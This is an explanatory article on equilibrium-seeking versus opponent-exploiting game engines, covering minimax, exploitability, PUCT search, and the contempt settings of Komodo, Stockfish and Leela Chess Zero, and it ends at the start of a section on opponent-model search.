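# Game engines tuned to beat people, and engines that seek equilibrium play

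## Two aims for a game program: a guaranteed result, or the most wins against likely opponents

Game-playing programs choose moves in games such as chess, Go or poker, and the best-known ones became famous by beating champions. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. A program that tries to play as well as possible can have either of two aims. It can look for a strategy that no opponent can beat, or for the strategy that wins most often against the opponents it is going to meet. The two aims can call for different moves against people, because people overlook things and have habits.

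The terms for describing this difference come from game theory. Its clearest results apply to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Chess, Go and two-player poker are examples.

### A guarantee or a best response

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, one of the first papers on the subject, Shannon (1950) distinguished pure strategies, which always pick the same move in the same position, from mixed strategies, which choose partly at random.

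Minimax play means choosing the move whose result is best if the opponent replies perfectly. In a small example of Shannon's, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine positions, each scored from White's point of view. Black's best replies hold White to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first. The choice depends only on the lowest score for each move, so White would reject the second move even if it won outright against Black's other two replies.

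A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Every finite game has at least one, a result of John Nash's that *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) restates. In two-player zero-sum games the equilibrium and minimax ideas are equivalent, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, explain. Write $u(x,y)$ for player 1's average result when player 1 uses strategy $x$ and player 2 uses strategy $y$. Then there is a single number $V$ for which

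$$\max_{x}\,\min_{y}\,u(x,y)\;=\;V\;=\;\min_{y}\,\max_{x}\,u(x,y)$$

On the left is the most that player 1 can secure against the worst possible opponent. On the right is the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. Both equal $V$, the value of the game, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least that much on average, whoever sits opposite. *Student of Games* (2021) describes this as "perfect defence". (With more than two players the guarantee means much less.)

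A best response is the strategy that earns the most against one given opponent strategy. To find it, a program needs an opponent model, which is any part of the program that represents what the opponent will do. The model can be a single number for the opponent's strength or a full predictor of moves. Exploitative play means departing from equilibrium to profit from the mistakes the opponent model predicts.

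The price of departing has a standard measure. A strategy's exploitability is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against an opponent who knows it and plays a best response. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. (For a pair of strategies, Timbers and colleagues average the figure over the two players.)

Rock-paper-scissors, played for one point a round, is a simple example of all this. The value of the game is 0 because the players' situations are identical, and the equilibrium strategy is to play each option at random a third of the time. Suppose the opponent habitually plays rock in half the rounds, and paper and scissors in a quarter each.

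| Choice | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Uniform play earns the average of the last column, which is 0, and it earns 0 against every other opponent too, even one who always plays rock. Always playing paper is the best response to the original opponent and earns an average of 0.25 a round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win a full point every round, and each of those losses cancels four rounds of average gains. The exploitability of always playing paper is therefore 1, the worst possible.

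The plan can fail even if the opponent never notices it. If the guess was wrong and the opponent's favourite is really scissors, with rock and paper at a quarter each, always playing paper loses an average of 0.25 a round from the start. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on programs that adapt to their opponents in poker, also warns that equilibrium play is safe but may win less than it could against a weak player, and that a best response can become highly exploitable when the opponent model is wrong. There is a separate literature on how much safety to give up for how much profit.

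Rock-paper-scissors makes exploitation look more valuable than it usually is, because its equilibrium strategy gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes. In most games, some moves are bad against everybody, and an equilibrium player gains when an opponent makes them. Timbers and colleagues measured this gain by playing a strategy very close to equilibrium against a poorly trained learning agent in two small games of hidden information. In Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, the near-equilibrium strategy won 30% of what a perfect exploiter could have won from the same agent. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, it won 87%. An equilibrium player can therefore forgo most of the available profit or only a small part of it, and we can't tell which from the definition of equilibrium alone.

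### Why chess separates the two aims so sharply

Following the founders of game theory, Shannon reasoned that because chess has no dice or hidden cards, every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. He thought master games suggested that the starting position is a draw, and this is still the general belief. An exact evaluation would therefore have only three values: +1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. A machine with such an evaluation would look at every position it could reach in one move and choose a position with the highest value.

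Several moves would usually have the same value, because by Shannon's figures a typical position has about 30 legal moves, and each can only be a win, a draw or a loss.

Suppose a program in a drawn position has two sensible moves. The first trades off the remaining pieces and leaves a draw that a beginner could hold. The second keeps the pieces on, and for the next ten turns the opponent has exactly one move that saves the draw. Both moves have a value of 0, so minimax ranks them equal. But if the opponent finds each saving move nine times out of ten, the chance of finding all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A program that plays perfectly would therefore win about 65% of the time with the second move, at no risk. Minimax doesn't account for how likely the opponent is to make a mistake, so a perfect minimax program would punish a mistake but would not favor the move that makes one more likely.

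The problem is worse in lost positions, where every move has a value of −1, so a move that sets a deep trap ranks equal to one that gives away another piece. Shannon joked that two players of unlimited intellect would survey the board, and then either one would resign or they would agree a draw. In an odds game, the stronger side accepts a handicap to make the contest more even. An engine that starts without its queen is, as far as anyone can tell, lost before its first move. Perfect play can't guide its choice of moves, so to win it has to rely on some assumption about the mistakes its opponent will make.

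An engine can choose between moves that lead to the same result without considering the opponent. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, databases list the exact result, and many also list the number of moves to checkmate, so an engine can pick the defence that lasts longest. But the longest defence may not be the hardest for a person to overcome, because forty obvious forced moves are easier to find than a mate in six that begins with a quiet retreat.

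In practice, no engine has exact values for ordinary positions. Shannon estimated that calculating the first move exactly would mean following about $10^{120}$ lines of play. He proposed an approximate evaluation, a weighted sum in which a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for things like weak pawns and mobility. This evaluation has a nearly continuous range of values. Shannon thought that was appropriate because, in practical play, being a queen ahead is an easy win, while winning from a pawn ahead may be very difficult.

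Between perfect players, an easy win and a difficult win are the same thing, so a scale that separates them assumes that somebody can make a mistake. Every practical chess evaluation contains a rough opponent model of this kind, usually without anyone having designed it as one. These models differ in whose mistakes they reflect. Shannon's weights came from the accumulated maxims of human players, but the evaluations in the strongest recent engines do not.

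Exploitability is a good measure in poker but of little use in chess. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, because an opponent who knows the line always beats the first and anyone beats the second. Chess programmers rely on match results instead, so the choice of opponents matters from the beginning.

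### How a game network chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Most of the engines relevant here follow its design. Instead of a hand-written formula, AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which is roughly a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value estimates the game's result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

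A value near 0 can mean a dead draw or a wild position that either side may win. In February 2019, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine in the AlphaZero family, switched from this single estimate to separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss, known as WDL (Lc0, 2023). These three numbers can distinguish an easy draw from a hard one, which the exact evaluation cannot.

The network's first guess is much weaker than the full program, which also searches ahead. Older engines searched by minimax. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) writes that generations of researchers learned that a program must try every move, because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples the possibilities and deliberately leaves some out. It worked much better than minimax in Go.

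AlphaZero and Leela use a version of this search named PUCT. The search builds a tree of positions one visit at a time. On each visit it starts from the current position and steps down the tree, at every position taking the move $a$ with the highest total of two terms:

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier visits reached through move $a$, $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for that move, $N(a)$ is its number of visits, $N$ is the total number of visits for all moves in that position, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits so far.

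Suppose that after 100 visits, with $c=2$, one move has a policy probability of 0.60, 90 visits and an average value of 0.10. Its total is $0.10+2\times0.60\times10/91$, or about 0.23. A second move has a policy probability of 0.05, 4 visits and an average value of 0.15. Its total is $0.15+2\times0.05\times10/5$, or 0.35, so the next visit goes to the second move. If the new positions there get low values, the move's average drops and the search returns to the first move. When the visits run out, the program plays the move with the most visits, though in training it adds some randomness.

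The same rule selects the opponent's moves in the tree, with the values reversed. After only a few visits, the simulated opponent plays roughly according to the network's initial estimate, which may be wrong. As visits accumulate, the search concentrates on the replies that are best for the opponent, until the simulated opponent plays about as well as the program can and PUCT resembles minimax.

As a result, more search, which normally makes an engine stronger, can make it weaker in odds games. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, had Leela play without its queen against a fixed opponent, using ordinary PUCT and varying only the number of positions it searched per move. Leela won 23% of the time at 100 positions, 35% at 800 and 25% at 20,000. More search helped at first, presumably because the engine saw more tactics. It then hurt because, beyond a certain depth, the engine was choosing moves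 against an opponent who would find every refutation, while the real opponent was fallible. Joshi describes the play at that stage as resembling that of the strongest engines in normal chess, which do worse at odds.

### What self-play teaches

AlphaZero's network starts with random settings and learns from self-play, that is, from games against itself. The program is given the rules of the game and no human games at all. In each position of a training game it runs the search and picks a move in proportion to the visits. When the game ends, training adjusts the network in two ways: the value output moves towards the result of the game, and the policy output moves towards the distribution of visits that the search produced. For one position this means reducing

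$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$$

where $z$ is the actual result, $v$ the network's estimate of it, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ the visit proportions and $\mathbf{p}$ the policy. (A further term keeps the network's weights small.) The improved network then guides better searches, which supply better training targets. In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, after four hours of this on thousands of specialised chips, and the fully trained version did not lose any of the 100 games of their match.

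Self-play tends towards equilibrium because each version of the program trains to beat the current one, which pushes it to fix any weakness that self-play exposes. If training reached a strategy that no change could improve against itself, that strategy would be a best response to itself, which in a symmetric game is an equilibrium.

The process may never get there. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock and always switches to the best response to its latest strategy cycles through paper, scissors and rock forever. In larger games, a program can have weaknesses that playing against copies of itself never exposes. Timbers and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by training their own version of AlphaZero, freezing it, and then training a second program solely to beat it. The second program had access to the frozen one's policy during its search. In Go, the frozen program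 won every game against two established Go programs, but the second program still learned to beat it at every search setting tested. It steered the game towards a nearly full board on which the frozen program predicted a win for itself until the final count.

The researchers acknowledge that the Go exploit depended on how computer Go environments score captured stones that haven't been removed, and that human players would have counted those games as wins for the AlphaZero agent. In chess, the exploiter beat an early version of the agent but not later ones. This is weak evidence that the later agents were sound, since they were still mediocre by engine standards and the researchers think the exploiter never won a game it could learn from. The experiment does show that a program can easily beat its usual opponents while remaining far from equilibrium.

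For play against people, the more important limit is that the training games are between copies of the program. The value output predicts how those games end, so it accounts only for the program's own errors, which are few in chess. When Joshi had Leela play 100 games against itself at 1,000 visits a move, with little randomness in the choice of moves, there was about one decisive game for every twenty draws. A copy of Leela that is a queen ahead almost never fails to win. A network trained only on such games therefore gets very little training signal to distinguish one queen-down position from another, although a tired club player would find some of them much harder to win than others.

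### Measuring who wins more often

The usual measure of strength in chess is the Elo rating, a number for each player that goes up after better results than expected and down after worse ones. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. They predict the expected score, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. For players with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the common formula is

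$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

If A is rated 200 points higher, the exponent is −0.5, and $E_A=1/(1+0.316)$, or about 0.76. A should score 76 points from 100 games. That could be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws, and the formula does not distinguish between them. The regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), use a table based on a slightly different curve. The table also gives 0.76 at 200 points, but at 400 points it gives 0.92 where the formula gives 0.91.

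Real games fit these curves only roughly. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, reports that results from 53,305 tournaments played between 2010 and 2014 did not follow FIDE's table, and FIDE compressed its whole rating scale in March 2024. A rating is also relative to the pool of players in which someone earned it. An engine's rating against other engines measures how well it does against opponents that rarely blunder, and the queen-odds results above show that the best settings against one kind of opponent can be the wrong settings against another.

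A rating gap is already a crude opponent model. It predicts how often the weaker player will lose, but not which positions that player will misjudge or which traps they will fall into. A program could also learn to predict the moves of players at a given level, learn the habits of one particular person, or perhaps learn something about how people think that would carry over to other games. Each of these is harder to learn than the last, and it isn't obvious that each one wins more games.

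## Contempt settings: telling an engine that its opponent is weaker

Since the 1990s, chess engines have had a setting called contempt, which uses a rating gap to model the opponent. It makes an engine evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. In its oldest form, it changes only the score of a draw.

### A penalty for draws

Engines traditionally measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and score a draw as 0. Mediocre Chess' programming guide *Contempt factor* describes the basic change, which is to score a repeated position as −50 instead of 0. The engine then accepts a draw by repetition only if it otherwise stands more than half a pawn worse. Scoring draws above 0 makes the engine more willing to draw, which suits games against stronger opponents.

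Komodo got its draw penalty after nearly drawing with a much weaker program at a tournament in Leiden. Komodo stood slightly worse and, because it scored a draw as 0, would have repeated moves, but the opponent avoided the repetition. Komodo's author, Don Dailey, wrote in a 2011 forum thread, *The importance of contempt*, that he had expected the new setting to be worth a couple of Elo points at most. He tested it by playing Komodo against a handicapped version about 270 points weaker, with roughly 9,500 games for each draw score.

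| Draw score (centipawns) | Komodo's score | Games drawn | Estimated gain in Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 83.7% | 19.9% | 0 |
| −10 | 84.4% | 18.4% | 11 |
| −20 | 85.2% | 17.1% | 22 |
| −30 | 85.5% | 16.1% | 29 |
| −40 | 84.7% | 16.5% | 19 |

Moving the draw score from 0 to −30 reduced draws by 3.8 per 100 games. Nearly all of these appear to have become wins, because losses stayed at about 6.4%. At −40, losses rose to about 7%. Each rating has a margin of error of about 9 points, so −30 may not be better than −40. Against an equal opponent, even −10 lowered Komodo's rating by 5 points or more.

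This kind of penalty has a narrow effect because it counts only when the search reaches an actual draw. An engine with a draw score of −30 will still trade queens into a quiet endgame that it will draw forty moves later. The developer of the older engine Crafty replied to Dailey that he had used a variable draw score for about 15 years, and that he also moved the evaluation towards that score in drawish positions, such as those with opposite-coloured bishops.

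### Stockfish: from a draw penalty to a bonus for tension

Stockfish began with the narrow version of contempt, a penalty for draws by repetition or under the fifty-move rule. Costalba (2012) added it on 5 October 2012 and called it "very crude and very basic". Eight days later he made the penalty shrink to zero towards the endgame, where it seemed to do harm.

The developers replaced this in December 2017. In a note on the change, republished on a testing site as *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625*, Nicolet (2017) pointed to a recent engine championship in which the strongest programs had kept slightly worse positions complicated instead of simplifying into a drawn endgame. The new version added contempt to the evaluation itself, as a bonus for Stockfish's side. A poster in the forum thread *To analysis.sesse.net owner* explains that this bonus halved as the game moved from middlegame to endgame.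 With a contempt of 40, simplifying therefore lowered Stockfish's evaluation by up to 20 centipawns, and Stockfish would accept a middlegame up to 40 centipawns worse rather than draw by repetition.

Contempt worked well against a weaker engine. Over 20,000 games, the current Stockfish outperformed the older Stockfish 7 by 121 Elo points without contempt and by 154 points with a contempt of 40. By the usual Elo formula, its expected score rose from about 67% to 71%.

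Choosing a default value was harder, because the program doesn't know who its opponent is, and many people use it to analyse games or prepare openings. After a discussion of 180 comments, Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, proposed 20 centipawns. The gain against Stockfish 7 had kept growing up to 40, but the limit came from games against an equal opponent, Stockfish's own current version. In those games, contempts of 10, 15 and 20 passed a test for no loss of strength, and 25 failed.

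Less than three weeks later, contempt began to vary with the evaluation. Cardanobile (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180209-1807*, gives the rule as

$$\text{contempt}=x+y\cdot\text{eval}$$

with $x$ set to 18 centipawns and the second term limited to 20 centipawns either way. A Stockfish that was two pawns ahead used a contempt of 38, and one that was two pawns behind used −2. The engine therefore kept the tension when it was ahead and became willing to simplify when it was behind. The case for adding this was a small gain in testing. In 110,052 fast games against the previous version, the new one won 24,614 and lost 23,938. A separate match of 19,369 slower games put the gain at 1.5 Elo points, with a margin of 2.9. These were games between near-identical programs, so whatever Stockfish gained here was a general improvement and had little to do with weak opponents.

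The new default also affected analysis. One user in the thread *New Stockfish contempt* complained that after 1.e4 the engine showed Black as slightly better. It was Black's turn, so Stockfish analysed from Black's side and gave Black the bonus. In April, syzygy1 (2018) added an option in *Dev Builds » 20180418-1549* to switch contempt off during analysis or fix it to one colour.

Stockfish's developers removed its contempt setting on 21 June 2021. The year before, the program had switched from its hand-written "classical" evaluation to NNUE, a neural network small enough to run inside a fast traditional search. According to Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*, the developers had tried hard to make contempt work with NNUE, "but nothing really worked". He advised anyone who still wanted the setting to download a version from July 2020. In the thread *Stockfish no longer has contempt*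 (2021), one participant argued that Stockfish's approach was incompatible with NNUE, while another saw no reason why the kind of evaluation should matter. A likely difficulty is that the classical evaluation kept separate scores for the middlegame and the endgame, which made it easy to give the endgame half the middlegame bonus, whereas the network produces one number. Adding a constant to that number changes how positions compare with an exact draw but not how they compare with one another.

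Stockfish dropped the part of contempt that represented a weaker opponent. It kept the part that varied with the evaluation, which helped against equal opponents, under the name "trend".

### Komodo's advice for games against people

Komodo's makers went further than Stockfish's in recommending values for human opponents. The manual for versions 9.3 and 9.4, ChessBase's *Engine parameters*, describes a contempt setting that discourages draws and early piece trades. It recommends 0 against near-equal engines and at least 25 against any person, including the world champion. It suggests 50 for grandmasters, 75 for masters and 100 for strong amateurs. It also gives a rule of thumb, which is to subtract the opponent's rating from 3400 (the estimated rating of Komodo 9.3 on a four-core computer) and divide by 15. This gives 60 for a grandmaster rated 2500 and 80 for a master rated 2200.

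For odds games, the manual sets contempt to a third of the initial disadvantage. If a one-minute search shows Komodo 3.5 pawns down after giving up a knight, the contempt should be 117.

The person's rating and the engine's come from different pools of players, so even the gap between them is partly a guess. The manual reports no match results for its settings for human opponents. In another forum thread, *Equal opponent is it ever wise to use Komodo contempt?*, Laskos described contempt as an external factor supplying information about the opponent's strength that the evaluation lacks. That description fits all the versions so far, which add one fact about the opponent and use a fixed bonus to turn it into a style of play.

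### How Leela's contempt uses the chance of a draw

A fixed bonus can discourage trades, but it can't distinguish a tense middlegame from a dull one with the same pieces, as Leela's win, draw and loss probabilities can. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) compares two drawn games from the final of an engine championship. In one, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 from move 22 on, while Leela's estimated chance of a draw stayed below 50% until about move 50. In the other, Leela's probabilities indicated a dead draw from early on.

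Leela's developers first tried a plain draw score, which they added in March 2020. According to Lc0, it had little effect on which openings the engine chose. Version 0.30.0, released on 21 July 2023, introduced a different method, WDL contempt, which changes the win and loss probabilities based on the players' strength.

The method imagines that each game ends with some margin in the engine's favour. The engine wins if the margin is above +1 and loses if it is below −1, and anything between is a draw. The margin is uncertain, with a centre $\mu$ and a spread $s$. If it follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal one, the chances of a win and a loss are

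$$W=\frac{1}{1+e^{(1-\mu)/s}},\qquad L=\frac{1}{1+e^{(1+\mu)/s}}$$

The network supplies $W$ and $L$, and solving the two equations gives the centre and the spread:

$$s=\frac{2}{\ln(1/W-1)+\ln(1/L-1)},\qquad \mu=\frac{\ln(1/L-1)-\ln(1/W-1)}{\ln(1/W-1)+\ln(1/L-1)}$$

(When $\mu=1$, the chance of winning is exactly 50%. Leela also uses $\mu$ as its displayed evaluation, so +1.00 on the screen means an even chance of a win.)

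Contempt then moves the centre in the engine's favour by an amount proportional to the square of the spread, and the program calculates new probabilities from the result:

$$\mu'=\mu+k\,s^2$$

Here $k$ depends on the assumed strength of the two players. The square became more widely known through ChessEngineLab's blog post *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*. The blogger had invented a similar measure without the square and then heard from a Leela developer.

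Squaring $s$ is plausible if the rest of the game is a long series of small errors by both players. The variance of the sum of these errors is proportional to $s^2$ and grows with the amount of error still to come. The more accurate player's advantage grows at the same rate, so it should also be proportional to $s^2$.

In one balanced position, each side wins 20% of the time and 60% of games are drawn. In another, each side wins 5% of the time and 90% are drawn. Both have $\mu=0$ and an expected score of 0.5, so an engine without contempt rates them equally.

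| | First position | Second position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win / draw / loss from the network | 20% / 60% / 20% | 5% / 90% / 5% |
| Spread $s$ | 0.721 | 0.340 |
| Square of the spread | 0.520 | 0.115 |
| Shift in $\mu$ for the same contempt | 0.30 | 0.067 |
| New chance of a win | 27.5% | 6.0% |
| New chance of a loss | 14.2% | 4.1% |
| New expected score | 0.567 | 0.509 |

With contempt, Leela chooses the first position, and would do so even if that position were slightly worse to begin with. This is how the setting leads the engine to take risks.

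The method also helps with lost positions. Suppose an engine that has given odds can reach either of two positions with an expected score of 0.11. In the first it wins 2% of games and draws 18%, and in the second it wins 0.2% and draws 21.6%. A contempt setting three times as strong as the one in the table raises the first expected score to about 0.29 and the second to only 0.18, so the engine chooses the first position, where it has a better chance of winning.

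Real positions can differ greatly in sharpness. ChessEngineLab compared two positions that Stockfish evaluates at about −0.5. One comes from a 2021 game between Fabiano Caruana and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, in which White was a piece and three pawns down but Black had serious trouble developing. Its squared spread was 1.8, against 0.14 for the other, so the same contempt would shift its centre about thirteen times as far. When the author removed the queens and rooks from an equal position in one of his own games, the squared spread fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Leela's contempt therefore discourages exchanges without an explicit rule against them, provided the network correctly predicts a smaller spread for the simpler position.

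Ajedrecista showed in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2* that the squared spread depends only on "drawelo", a parameter older rating programs used to describe how often equal players draw. In a reply, Oliver Roese showed that the much simpler expression $WL/D$, where $D$ is the chance of a draw, ranks positions in the same order.

### Ratings, accuracy and the published values for knight odds

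Users set $k$ indirectly, by entering the engine's assumed rating advantage (Contempt) and its own assumed rating (WDLCalibrationElo). The calibration rating represents accuracy. Less accurate players draw less often, so a lower rating widens the spread. Widening it from 0.34 to 0.72 would cut the chance of a draw in the example above from 90% to 60%. *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* applies both settings to a game between Vidit Gujrathi and Magnus Carlsen at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. A calibration rating of 2800 lowered the chance of a draw throughout the game but left the overall course of the graph much the same. A contempt of 100 for Black then made Leela treat White as a 2700 player.

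The ratings refer to fast games, and Lc0 suggests adding 50 points for each doubling of thinking time. A reference value gives the program the network's predicted draw rate from the starting position, which was about 58% for strong networks in 2023. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, users can also list contempt values for opponents by name, and the program picks the matching one.

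A third setting, WDLEvalObjectivity, affects only the evaluation that Leela displays. At 0, Leela shows the shifted values that its search uses, and at 1, it tries to undo the shift and show an objective evaluation.

The developers published two sets of values for games in which Leela starts without a knight. The second appeared in early 2024 in Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*.

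| Setting | July 2023 | Early 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leela's assumed rating | 2700 | 3300 |
| Assumed advantage (Contempt) | 250 | 450 |
| Implied rating of the opponent | 2450 | 2850 |
| Objectivity of the displayed evaluation | 0 | 0 |

I'm inclined to call these ratings tuning constants, because they started as descriptions of players and ended as whatever values produced good games. They shouldn't be read as describing the people Leela was playing. An opponent rated 2850 would be about as strong as the world champion, and most visitors to an online chess site are far weaker. The developers had also changed the values several times and used new code, so the two columns may not be on quite the same scale.

 

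Leela Chess Zero's team turns contempt off when the opponent is equally strong. Its list of tournament settings includes a contempt of 0 for a championship final between the two best engines.

### Opening preparation, and what goes wrong

Human players can use the same settings to look for openings that suit a particular opponent. The Lc0 project recommends entering one's own rating and the expected advantage, then halving the effect as a compromise between realistic and objective evaluation. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler set White's rating to 2700 and Black's to 2300. Within a couple of minutes, he says, Lc0 produced an outrageous and almost unknown idea in a well-known line. Readers of his article reproduced it as 5.g4 in the Semi-Slav Defence, which advances a pawn where players usually develop a piece or exchange pawns.

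Sadler warns against having Stockfish or Komodo play out an idea that Leela found with contempt on. They evaluate the position without the assumption that justified the move, so they try to retreat to a slightly worse endgame that they can hold. Instead, he had Leela play the idea against him with contempt still on.

Too much contempt leads to overplay. Leela's developers told Sadler that 400 points was pushing the limit, though he was comfortable with the ideas he got. The same contempt has a stronger effect at lower ratings. One reader reproduced 5.g4 at a calibration rating of 2700, but at 1800 or 2200 Leela moved its king from e1 to d2, c3 and then c2 on moves 5 to 8. This was partly due to a bug that roughly doubled contempt for ratings below 2800. Version 0.31.0 brought the program's internal rating model closer to the ratings of human players, according to Leela Chess Zero's release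 notes.

The search also limits the effect of contempt. Contempt changes the network's value output but not its policy, so PUCT still starts with the moves that the policy favors against an equal opponent. A risky move with a low policy probability needs many visits before the search reflects its higher value, so the Lc0 project recommends searching at least 10,000 positions.

The most serious failures came from the network. Lc0 reported reasonable play at odds of up to a rook and a knight, but poor play when Leela started without a bishop. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, from December 2024, explains that ordinary networks seemed to "hallucinate" the missing bishops back onto the board and neglected the pawn weaknesses left by their absence. Such positions rarely occur in normal self-play, so the network had little chance to learn about them. Contempt can't repair this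 because it only transforms the network's probabilities, so if the network wrongly rates a position as safe, the transformed probabilities are wrong too.

The developers also noticed that the best contempt setting for larger handicaps was close to the best one for a missing knight. They concluded that contempt mainly helped the engine play a reasonable opening and avoid forced exchanges, whatever the size of the handicap. Their later odds bot uses a specially trained network and no longer relies on contempt.

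### An opponent with a rating and no habits

WDL contempt represents the opponent by a rating gap and a level of accuracy. Neither is specific to people, apart from the later adjustment of the rating scale. The controlled tests of the older settings didn't involve people either. Dailey used a handicapped Komodo as the weaker player, and the Stockfish tests used an earlier Stockfish. These tests show that avoiding draws and simplification helps against a weaker engine. It probably helps against a weaker person too, but Sadler points out that wild, tactical play isn't always the right choice, since it depends on the strengths of both players. Leela's contempt would work poorly against a person who calculates well but handles quiet endgames badly, and no value of the setting can represent that combination.

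Contempt makes the opponent inside the search tree prefer quiet positions, but that opponent doesn't make human mistakes. With enough visits, it still finds the refutations, as in ordinary PUCT. Joshi's search-contempt alters those replies.

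## Searching for moves that a fallible opponent will answer badly

Contempt changes how an engine scores a position, but its search still assumes the best replies from the opponent. Another way to allow for a fallible opponent is to search the replies the opponent will probably play. The engine can then set traps, because it can calculate that a risky move is worth playing if the opponent will usually answer it badly.

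### When a trap is worth setting

Suppose a program has two moves, and score them from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Move A is worth 0.5 whatever the opponent does. Move B is worth 0.1 if the opponent finds the refutation and 0.9 if not. Minimax gives B a value of 0.1 and plays A. A program that puts the chance of the refutation at $q$ gives B a value of

$$0.1\,q+0.9\,(1-q)=0.9-0.8\,q$$

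which is above 0.5 whenever $q$ is below one half. At $q=0.3$, for example, B is worth 0.66.

More generally, let $s$ be the value of the safe move, $f$ the value of the trap if it fails and $w$ its value if it works. The trap is the better choice if

$$q<\frac{w-s}{w-f}$$

so a great deal depends on what a failed trap costs.

| Situation | Safe move | Trap fails | Trap works | Trap pays if the chance of refutation is below |
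| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% |
| A trap that risks little | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 89% |
| A position that is already lost | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 97% |

This kind of search suits odds games, where the program starts in a lost position and nearly any gamble is worth taking. In a level position, a gamble risks the half point from a draw, so it is worth taking only when there is good reason to expect a mistake.

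The main danger is that the program has the wrong $q$. If the chance of the refutation is really 0.7 instead of 0.3, move B scores 0.34 on average, which is 0.16 less than A. The problem remains in lost positions, which usually offer several traps. The program has to compare them, and a small error in the probabilities can make it choose the wrong one.

### Early models of a fallible opponent

Donkers (2003), in *Nosce Hostem*, a doctoral thesis on searching with opponent models, reviews methods going back to 1970. One of the simplest came from Reibman and Ballard in 1983. Their program ranks the opponent's replies from best to worst and gives the reply of rank $r$ a probability proportional to

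$$(1-p)^{\,r-1}$$

where $p$ is the opponent's accuracy. At $p=1$ the opponent always finds the best reply, and as $p$ approaches 0 the replies become equally likely. The value of a position with the opponent to move is the average value of the replies, weighted by these probabilities.

If the opponent has only two replies to move B, this method never plays B, because the refutation ranks first and always gets more than half the probability. If there is a second harmless reply, also worth 0.9 to the program, and $p$ is 0.2, the refutation's probability falls to 41%, B's value rises to 0.57, and the program plays B. The added reply can change the decision this way even if it is a legal move that no person would consider.

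As Donkers points out, the method also ignores how difficult the position is. An obvious recapture and a quiet move that masters overlook get the same probability if both rank first. The ranking also uses values that already include the opponent's later mistakes, so the model describes a player who foresees those mistakes and makes them anyway.

### Queen against rook

The chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook is a good test of such ideas, because a database shows exactly how much worse each move is than the best one. The side with the queen normally wins, but with difficulty. In 1977, the chess machine Belle used a complete database of the endgame to defend the rook's side against grandmaster Walter Browne. Each of the two games started from a position in which perfect play wins the rook in 31 moves, and Browne had 50 under the fifty-move rule. The first game was a draw.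 In the second, he captured the rook on move 50.

Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, and in articles from the same period, studied whether the losing side could do better by aiming for mistakes. Donkers describes three programs that Jansen matched against people in this endgame, all with access to the database:

- One chose at random among the optimal moves, those that put off the loss for as long as possible.
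- Another chose the optimal move that left the opponent with the smallest proportion of correct replies.
- The last used rules of thumb about human play to estimate the probability of each reply. It could also play a move that shortened its defence, up to a fixed limit.

The program with the rules of thumb got better results against people than either kind of optimal play. Its advantage came from information about people, since all three programs had complete information about the endgame. The setting was unusually favourable, though, because the database gave the exact number of moves each gamble would lose, so the only uncertainty was about the opponent.

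Jansen also worked out the general conditions under which speculating on an opponent's mistakes helps. The program's predictions must be fairly accurate, and the opponent must make some mistakes but not too many. The upper limit makes sense because ordinary good moves already beat an opponent who makes mistakes all the time.

### Opponent-model search

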